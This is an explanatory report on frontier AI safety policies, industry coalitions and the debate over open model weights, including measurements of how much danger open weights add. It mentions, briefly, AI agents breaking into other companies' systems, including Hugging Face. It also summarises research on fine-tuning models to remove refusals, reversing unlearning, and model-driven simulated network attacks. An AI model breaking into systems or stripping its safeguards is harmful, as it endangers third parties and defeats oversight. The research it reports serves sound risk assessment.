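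A fixed baseline for the thresholds would be a partial remedy. Google already defines its misuse levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether an outcome is possible without general-purpose AI. Google considers other companies' models only when it later decides what risk to accept. Requiring strong evidence at that step would be safer, especially for an irreversible release.

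### Who sets the threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, and each company chose its own thresholds. These companies have a financial interest in where those limits fall. Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. A seller of closed models gains if strict limits keep free competitors off the market, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that runs on its chips.

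The companies also judge their own results. At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk rating, and either of them can approve its deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds the latest version of the framework better overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. In the clause on open release, for example, Google doesn't say how it would measure the benefits or who outside the company would check.

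A biased author can still be right about the danger, so these complaints don't refute any of the four premises. They are a reason to have someone other than the companies set the thresholds and run the tests. Amodei's support for compulsory testing is a partial step towards that. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence against the charge of protectionism, since Anthropic would probably have gained customers from a ban. An independent tester would also need to consult developers of open models, who would notice if a benchmark penalised openness without measuring danger.

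### Weights from abroad

A limit on American developers wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally dangerous model. Hassabis hopes his proposed standards body will lead to international rules, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval. He offers only access to the American market, which is a weak incentive for a company that gives its model away worldwide. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

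Google says in its framework that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole frontier AI field applies them. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A shared interest seems plausible for pandemics, which spread across borders, but much less so for hacking tools, which a government can aim at its enemies. The export controls he supports are a backup, since developers abroad would find it harder to train dangerous models with fewer advanced chips.

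Without an international agreement, one country's limit on releasing weights can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and only while its developers are ahead. Software companies can use the delay to repair flaws that attackers could find with the new model. Vaccines and other biological defences take longer to develop, so a lead of a few months would help much less with them. The limit may also lead businesses that want to download a capable model to choose a Chinese one. Once a comparable foreign model is freely available, the case for withholding the American one is weak unless releasing it would still give attackers something new.

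## Which developers stay outside which bodies, and why

Most large developers can't be classed simply as open or closed. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, belong to both the Frontier Model Forum and Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, and Meta helped found the AI Alliance before it closed its own best model. The table shows where 15 developers stood in early December 2026.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Founder of the AI Alliance | July 2026 letter | Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFA talks | Recent open-weight release | Flagship closed? |
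|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Signed | No | Yes | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Signed | No | Yes | Gemma 4 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Signed | No | No | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Signed | Yes | No | Phi-4 family | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Signed | Yes | No | Chronos-2, for forecasting | Yes |
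| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | No | Signed, as SpaceX | Yes | No | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Signed | Yes | No | Nemotron 3 family | No |
| IBM | No | Yes | Signed | Yes | No | Granite 4 family | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed | Yes | No | Shieldstral, a safety filter (August 2026) | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Signed | Yes | No | Command A, for non-commercial use | No |
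| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | V4 series | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | Qwen family | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | No | No | No | No | GLM-5 series | No |

The table draws on evidence from different months, with Microsoft's list of signatories dating from August, press reports on the planned Standards Authority (SAFA) from September, and Nvidia's list of partners from late October. "Flagship" here means a developer's most capable general-purpose model. Developers often publish small models, so some have probably released something newer than the table shows.

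### Companies on both sides

Meta has changed its practice the most. It moved from the downloadable Llama models to the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then partly back to open release with Muse Glimmer in August. Until it publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it has promised, its practice is close to Google's, with a closed flagship and other models available for download.

Mark Zuckerberg's public argument has changed less than Meta's releases. In an August essay, he said that the power and benefits of advanced AI should be spread widely instead of belonging to a handful of companies, institutions or governments (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta can say this whether it releases a model openly or only hosts it, because cheap access to a hosted model also spreads the benefits, although Meta keeps the power to decide what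 that model will do.

OpenAI and Google each publish the weights of some models but sell their best models as closed products. The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and OpenAI later launched a new generation of hosted models. Google's Gemma probably also serves a commercial purpose, because it gets developers used to Google's tools without giving competitors a copy of Gemini.

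Microsoft is more committed to open release than either. Willison credits it with shepherding the July letter, and it publishes the weights of its small Phi models. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service, so it earns money whether customers choose open or closed models, as long as they run them on its cloud.

Amazon is in a similar position, as it is a large investor in Anthropic and hosts both open and closed models on its cloud. It joined the Open Secure AI Alliance on 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon contributed Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, and Cedar, a language for setting what an agent may do. Neither contribution includes model weights, so a company can be a full partner in the alliance and keep its best models closed.

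Belonging to both sides costs these companies little, because neither side obliges them to publish weights or to withhold them.

### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

Meta is in the Forum, so it evidently doesn't object to all cooperation with competitors. Zuckerberg mainly objects to a coordinated slowdown. On 15 September, three days after Dario Amodei called for one, Zuckerberg wrote on X that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace safe training requires. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he expects any laboratory that neglects alignment to fall behind, because people will increasingly choose models based on trust. He also said that companies face "significant" liability if their models cause harm.

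His example was Muse, which Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He added that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas and devotes most of its computing power to products rather than self-improving AI. He said other laboratories could do the same.

The delay shows that a company can act alone. It is weaker evidence that companies will do so when waiting would put them at a greater disadvantage, such as just after a competitor has launched something better. The argument about trust applies to faults that customers dislike, such as an agent deleting their files, but not to help with a cyberattack, which the customer has asked for.

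Liability can be a strong incentive, but it often comes late. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The settlement, in which Meta did not admit wrongdoing, came years after the products had spread around the world. With open weights, a court might also have to divide fault between the developer and someone who had altered the model.

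ETV Bharat describes Zuckerberg as rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards, which goes further than his arguments about a slowdown. He also said there should be a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". A body that set qualifications for evaluators could help create that ecosystem, but it could also keep the number of evaluators small if the qualifications were too strict.

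Meta's absence from the SAFA talks may have little to do with this argument. 李 reports that Meta was not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so the three founders may never have invited it. Meta could also reasonably dislike having competitors write its tests.

Meta's absence from the Open Secure AI Alliance is harder to explain, and the company appears to have given no reason. Its closed flagship model can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon also have closed flagships and still joined.

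### Nvidia's objections and its purchase of Hugging Face

Jensen Huang objects to new regulation in general more than to any particular body. At a meeting on AI convened by King Charles in September, he said that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He also thinks market forces can manage the risks, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). Thomas includes him among the executives who fear that regulation would hurt American companies competing with Chinese ones.

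Regulating products would roughly mean that a medical chatbot has to meet medical rules and a self-driving car has to meet road safety rules, while the underlying model needs no separate approval. This approach works for businesses that sell products, since a regulator can inspect the product and fine the seller. It has little effect on someone who downloads a model and uses it privately to write malicious code, because that person isn't selling anything.

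According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, Huang told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that a company that believes its product is unsafe can decide not to launch it. He said governments already had plenty of laws to apply, and called the current debate a "distraction". But he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if they really couldn't contain their experiments.

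That remedy is more drastic than anything SAFA's founders have proposed. It also makes Huang's position harder to maintain, because somebody would have to judge whether a laboratory could contain its experiments. A court applying existing law would usually make that judgment after the damage was done. An inspector could make it earlier only with agreed tests and reports of previous escapes, both of which SAFA is supposed to provide.

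Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to take this view. Developers who train more slowly need fewer chips, while free models encourage more companies to buy chips and run AI themselves. In March 2026, Nvidia also recruited eight AI companies, including Mistral, to develop open frontier models on its cloud service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*.

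In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing model weights, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia also makes the chips that run many open models and develops some of the models itself. Hugging Face will sometimes have to decide whether to take down a dangerous model, and its owner now gains from almost every download. Microsoft already owned GitHub, so two of the main sites that host model weights belong to companies that signed the July letter.

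Hugging Face helped found the AI Alliance in 2023 and signed the July letter before Nvidia confirmed the deal, so the purchase does not show that Hugging Face holds its views on openness for Nvidia's sake. But the two companies' positions on openness should no longer be counted as separate.

None of Huang's arguments explains why Nvidia is outside the Forum, which has no power to regulate anyone. Nvidia develops large models and is one of the twelve companies that METR lists as having published a safety policy, so it might well qualify for membership. The Forum doesn't appear to publish the names of applicants, so it is impossible to tell whether Nvidia, or any other developer outside the Forum, was turned down or never applied.

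### SpaceXAI

Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, so his company, SpaceXAI, can't be outside SAFA for Zuckerberg's reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow development and now face an antitrust lawsuit over the agreement. Musk doesn't seem to have explained why SpaceXAI is missing from the standards talks.

There are two plausible reasons for staying out. Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, so working with it on a private standards body would be awkward. The lawsuit over the slowdown is also a good reason for any company to avoid new agreements with competitors until a court rules.

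SpaceXAI's absence from the Forum may have more to do with its safety record. The Forum wants members to have documented, working safety reviews. SpaceXAI has published a safety policy, but in July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and the company had to remove posts and apologise. It is unknown whether the Forum would hold this against an applicant.

SpaceXAI is more clearly committed to the open coalitions. It has promised to publish the Grok weights, but so far it has tended to publish those of old models, such as Grok 2.5, whose weights it released in August 2025 after newer versions had replaced it.

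### Mistral, Cohere and newer laboratories

The French company Mistral has a more direct interest in open weights than most signatories. It sells to European businesses and governments that want to control the AI they depend on, and running a model on their own machines gives them that control. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) asks whether Mistral could counter threats to Europe's independence in AI. Mistral's most recent contribution to open security tools is Shieldstral, a model that checks text and images for unsafe content. Mistral released it in August under a licence that allows almost any use.

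Mistral appears not to have said why it is outside the Forum. It promised governments in May 2024 that it would publish a safety policy, but METR's December 2025 list doesn't include the company. Mistral would therefore have struggled at that time to show the documentation the Forum requires. It may also see little benefit in joining a body whose six members are all American. Its closest commercial partner on open models is Nvidia, which is also an investor in the company.

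IBM is also missing from METR's list, though it made the same promise. It has its own organisation, the AI Alliance. Its Granite models are mostly small and meant for business use, so it might not meet the Forum's test of frontier capability either.

The Canadian developer Cohere has published a safety policy, so the lack of one doesn't explain its absence. It has objected more openly than the others. Ingham reports that Cohere opposed Anthropic's call for laboratories to set safety standards jointly. Its concern is reasonable, because it would have to follow standards it hadn't helped to write.

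Smaller laboratories made a similar complaint about the White House in August. Nolan describes a meeting there on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which was meant to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, so companies that weren't invited can't prepare for its tests, while those that attended can start at once.

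New laboratories have the most trouble meeting the Forum's membership conditions. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, can hire experienced safety researchers but can't yet have a long record of safety reviews. Reflection AI, a start-up that plans to build open frontier models, has the same problem. Both are partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which doesn't require such a record. If the Forum wants to influence how new developers behave, it could let them attend some of its working groups before they qualify for membership.

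Developers outside the Forum miss its members' warnings about flaws, but this may soon matter less. On 4 August the Linux Foundation asked for comments on a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance is drafting. NVIDIA says the exchange would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, tell the people affected, and look for recurring failures. It would also publish advice based on its findings, so even a developer that belonged to no industry body could benefit.

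The industry could then have two warning systems with different members. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other companies' computers in 2026, belong to the Forum but not to the alliance. Microsoft and Amazon are the only developers in the table that belong to both, and confidentiality rules might stop them from passing a warning from one system to the other.

### The closed developers outside Nvidia's alliance

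OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. They more likely chose to stay out than were excluded, since Nvidia invited governments, industry and researchers to join when it announced the alliance, but none of the three appears to have given a reason. The headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* suggests that Nvidia excluded them, saying there was "no room" for them.

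The announcement alone would give OpenAI enough reason to stay out. It contrasts open tools with defences inside "a few opaque systems", and its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. Anthropic would find the text just as hard to endorse, because it sells no open models and rejects the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

Google's absence is partial, because the partners include Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. Wiz has contributed an AI system that searches code for flaws. Google also signed the letter praising open weights. It may prefer not to join a group led by Nvidia, whose AI chips compete with Google's.

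### Chinese developers

The main Chinese developers belong to none of the bodies in the table, but they have made their own safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China published these in December 2024 with 17 companies as the first signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It is less clear whether Moonshot signed. The alliance, which dates from 2017, is closer to the state than any of the American bodies because several Chinese ministries back it and a government research institute runs its secretariat.

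The signatories promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, and to test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. Most of these commitments would be familiar to Frontier Model Forum members.

The main difference is that the Chinese commitments appear to set no capability thresholds, so a company can follow them without deciding in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish. They also do not seem to discourage open release. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 less than a month after the commitments came out. By METR's count, no Chinese company had published a frontier safety policy a year later.

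The Western bodies have no published rule that excludes Chinese companies. The Frontier Model Forum's conditions concern ability, safety record and willingness to contribute, and don't mention nationality. The July letter is about "American AI leadership", but Mistral, Cohere and the German company Siemens signed it. Lenovo, a Beijing-based computer maker, also signed the letter and is a partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance. SAFA has not settled its membership rules.

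Chinese companies would face large practical obstacles to joining the Forum. Three of its members announced a plan in April to use it against Chinese copying of their models, and they could hardly discuss that plan there if DeepSeek were a member. US law is another obstacle, because the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and American companies need a licence to send it many kinds of technology. They might need legal advice each time they shared details of a security flaw with Zhipu. The Chinese companies may not want to join anyway, since their government prefers a global organisation to one led by the United States.

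Governments have had more success bringing the two sides together. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others.

### Whether business model predicts position

Axios suggested that what a company sells predicts its view of open weights, and the table of developers allows a rough test of this. The prediction is that a company that earns most of its money from its own models will keep its flagship closed and stay out of the open coalitions, while one that earns most of its money elsewhere will do the opposite. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are in the first group. The other eight are in the second, including SpaceXAI, whose parent company earns most of its money from satellites and rockets.

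Mistral and Cohere are hard to classify. They depend on their models, but much of what they sell is help with adapting a model and running it on a customer's own machines, and releasing open weights can advertise that help. They are therefore in the other group in the second row of the next table. The last row shows how well someone would do by making the same guess for every company, regardless of business model. The four Chinese companies count only in the first column of results because the coalitions are mostly about US policy.

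| Way of predicting | Flagship open or closed (15 developers) | Signed the July letter (11) | Joined the Open Secure AI Alliance (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 4 right, 11 wrong | 8 right, 3 wrong | 7 right, 4 wrong |
| Business model, with Mistral and Cohere moved | 6 right, 9 wrong | 10 right, 1 wrong | 9 right, 2 wrong |
| The same guess for everyone | 8 right, 7 wrong | 10 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 4 wrong |

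A company's business model is a poor predictor of whether it publishes the weights of its best models. Four companies fit the expected pattern: OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models and keep the best ones closed, while Nvidia and IBM earn most of their money elsewhere and publish theirs. But Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and Alibaba also earn most of their money elsewhere, and they keep their best models closed. The remaining five companies depend on their models but publish the weights of their best ones. DeepSeek's place in this last group is also uncertain because a hedge fund pays for much of its work, but reclassifying it would correct only one of the wrong predictions.

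It does somewhat better on the coalitions. Once Mistral and Cohere are moved, its only mistakes are OpenAI's signature on the letter and the absence of Google and Meta from Nvidia's alliance. However, it is easy to justify moving two companies after seeing which way they went. Even with both moved, the prediction about the letter is no better than guessing that everyone signed.

A company's competitive position explains its releases a little better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led on capability and keep their flagship models closed, while most of the companies behind them publish their weights, perhaps because free weights are the quickest way for a follower to win users. This rule fits ten of the 15 companies, but not Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI or Alibaba. Guessing the same answer for every company would get only two fewer right, and this rule too benefits from hindsight.

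Fifteen companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and several have mixed businesses. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about accusing a company of taking its position only for money. The accusation is most plausible for Nvidia, whose statements, purchases and income are all consistent with it. It explains much less about Mistral and Moonshot, which give away the same products they sell.

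### Bodies that both camps join

Companies that disagree about open weights still cooperate on problems that affect everyone. Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* names eight of the 15 developers in the table as founding sponsors of the coalition: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI. They work on dangers such as model theft, corrupted training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. A bank needs protection against prompt injection whether it rents a closed model or runs a downloaded one, so the members can write guidance without first agreeing on who should hold the weights.

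MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI tests, has an even wider range of members. Its best-known benchmarks measure how fast computers train and run models. In December 2024 it also released AILuminate, which tests how a model responds to thousands of risky prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Testers can run it on both open and closed models, but it measures how a model behaves as published, not how it could behave after someone modifies it. MLCommons' founding board in 2020 included people from Google, Nvidia, Facebook and Alibaba, so a Chinese developer has helped govern at least one American-based body that sets tests for AI.

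## How much danger open weights add

Technology companies, biosecurity researchers and civil liberties groups largely agree that an open-weight release should be judged by its marginal risk, but until 2025 they had very few measurements of that risk.

### A method for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted their method from computer security, where engineers work out how someone might attack a system before deciding what to protect. It has six steps:

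- name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have;
- work out how much of this harm already happens without open models;
- list the existing defences;
- look for evidence that open models make the harm worse despite those defences;
- estimate how easily defenders could adapt;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a scammer uses a downloaded model to write convincing emails. Scammers already write such emails themselves, and spam filters work the same way on both kinds. If filters catch both equally often, the model adds little danger, except perhaps by letting the scammer send more emails.

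Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. One was the use of AI to find software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, defenders could search their own code first, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model.

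In the other case, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Someone can fine-tune a downloaded image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, without the skill that Photoshop requires. Such images had already harmed people by 2024.

NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on powerful open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines and other existing technology, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public.

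NTIA recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists NTIA's recommendations, which include tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones.

NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another. Because researchers mostly study models that are already released, evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and can't account for harms nobody has thought of.

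Since then, the evidence has changed more than the method. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. By July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each applied stronger safeguards to a closed model as a precaution, because they thought the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers have also begun to measure what an open model could do after an attacker modifies it.

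### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most detailed measurement comes from OpenAI, which retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might before publishing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

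They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, another to do as well as possible in biology with a web browser, and a third to do the same in hacking. They then compared these with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

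Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it wouldn't answer, while the biology version beat the human experts. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

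The hacking version improved very little. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker may be able to make that many tries against a copy of the software on their own machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

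OpenAI concluded that the release would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release.

The comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same training. Other limitations make gpt-oss look safer than it may be. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

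A bigger problem is that the results go out of date quickly. The model's hacking failures were mostly ordinary ones, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have been working hard on these skills since, for reasons unrelated to hacking.

Open models have probably also overtaken o3 in general ability. On the index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, against 147.3 for o3, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's study was a good reason to release gpt-oss in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the open models people download now.

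Few other developers seem to have run this kind of test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether those partners tried to make the model more dangerous or only tested it as it was.

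### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that can survive the publication of a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well it survives by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

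A keyword filter flagged documents on topics such as pathogens. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program restored some of the harmless documents for the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of weapons-related biology, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

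This is a large improvement, but from a very low starting point. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training text. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part for an attacker is probably finding the right documents and recognising them, and this is the help a novice would want from the model.

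Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the knowledge directly, because a model that had never learned about a subject could still use a document placed in the conversation, for example by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked better together with a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

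The results are also hard to generalise because the models are small. Even the unfiltered model got only about half the questions right on a four-option test of the relevant biology, where guessing would get a quarter. A frontier model reasons much better, so it might work out some of what the filter removed.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. The two studies don't really conflict, because a model trained on half of a large biology collection still learns a lot of biology. A developer may have to filter much more strictly to get the effect O'Brien and colleagues found.

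Filtering seems less suited to removing hacking ability, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Z.ai reports on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. A developer would struggle to filter out an ability that emerges as the model gets better at writing code.

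Work from 2026 has not produced a robust solution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to make robust. Training a model to "unlearn" a subject has tended to hide the knowledge without deleting it, and researchers have restored it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Methods that aim for a mathematical guarantee haven't yet worked on a frontier-sized model.

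Defences are also hard to compare because each research team has chosen its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a common test, applied to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to prepare, so its length matters. The estimates from 2026 vary by several months:

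| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open and closed models, averaged since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

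The two most often cited estimates of the gap between open and closed models, Epoch's from May and UK AISI's, measure different things. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and averages the gap over several months of releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each of two open models with the closed model that did about as well on the institute's hacking tests.

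UK AISI tested open models on 70 short tasks and on long simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated attack, it fell short even of a closed model released seven months before it, so seven months slightly understates its lag. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

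Open models do not always trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, while UK AISI measured a narrower hacking gap than the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025.

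All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers train towards them. But the post also notes that people who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, CAISI and Epoch both run models in simple standard software rather than the coding tools the models were trained with.

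The marginal risk can be small even when the lag is short. If attackers can already trick a hosted model into helping them, an open model of the same ability adds mainly privacy and a lower price. But the price difference can be large, which would matter to an attacker who expects most attempts to fail. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

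### A simulated attack as a test of the lag

One of UK AISI's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", gives a way to check the estimate. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over an imitation corporate network of about 20 computers. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours.

A closed model first completed the simulated attack in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, apparently after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, one should have done the same between August and November.

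It happened sooner. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reported that Kimi K3 had finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was then offering the model only through its own service, but it published the weights later that month. The lag was about three months.

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts is weak evidence, however. A model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and Kimi K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The best two American models finished in six and seven attempts out of ten.

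Whether open-weight models have caught up therefore depends on whether a single success is enough. An open-weight model completed the attack once before the seven months were over, but as of early December 2026, after that period has ended, none appears to have done it reliably. GLM-5.3 is the obvious candidate, but no results for it on this attack seem to have come out.

Other tests found a wider gap. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security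 company Irregular found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over a long attack but solved nothing in the company's harder set.

The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters, Kimi K3 may add more danger than one would expect from its scores.

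Real companies are also harder to attack than the simulation, which has no security staff, does not penalize setting off alarms, and contains a deliberately built route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

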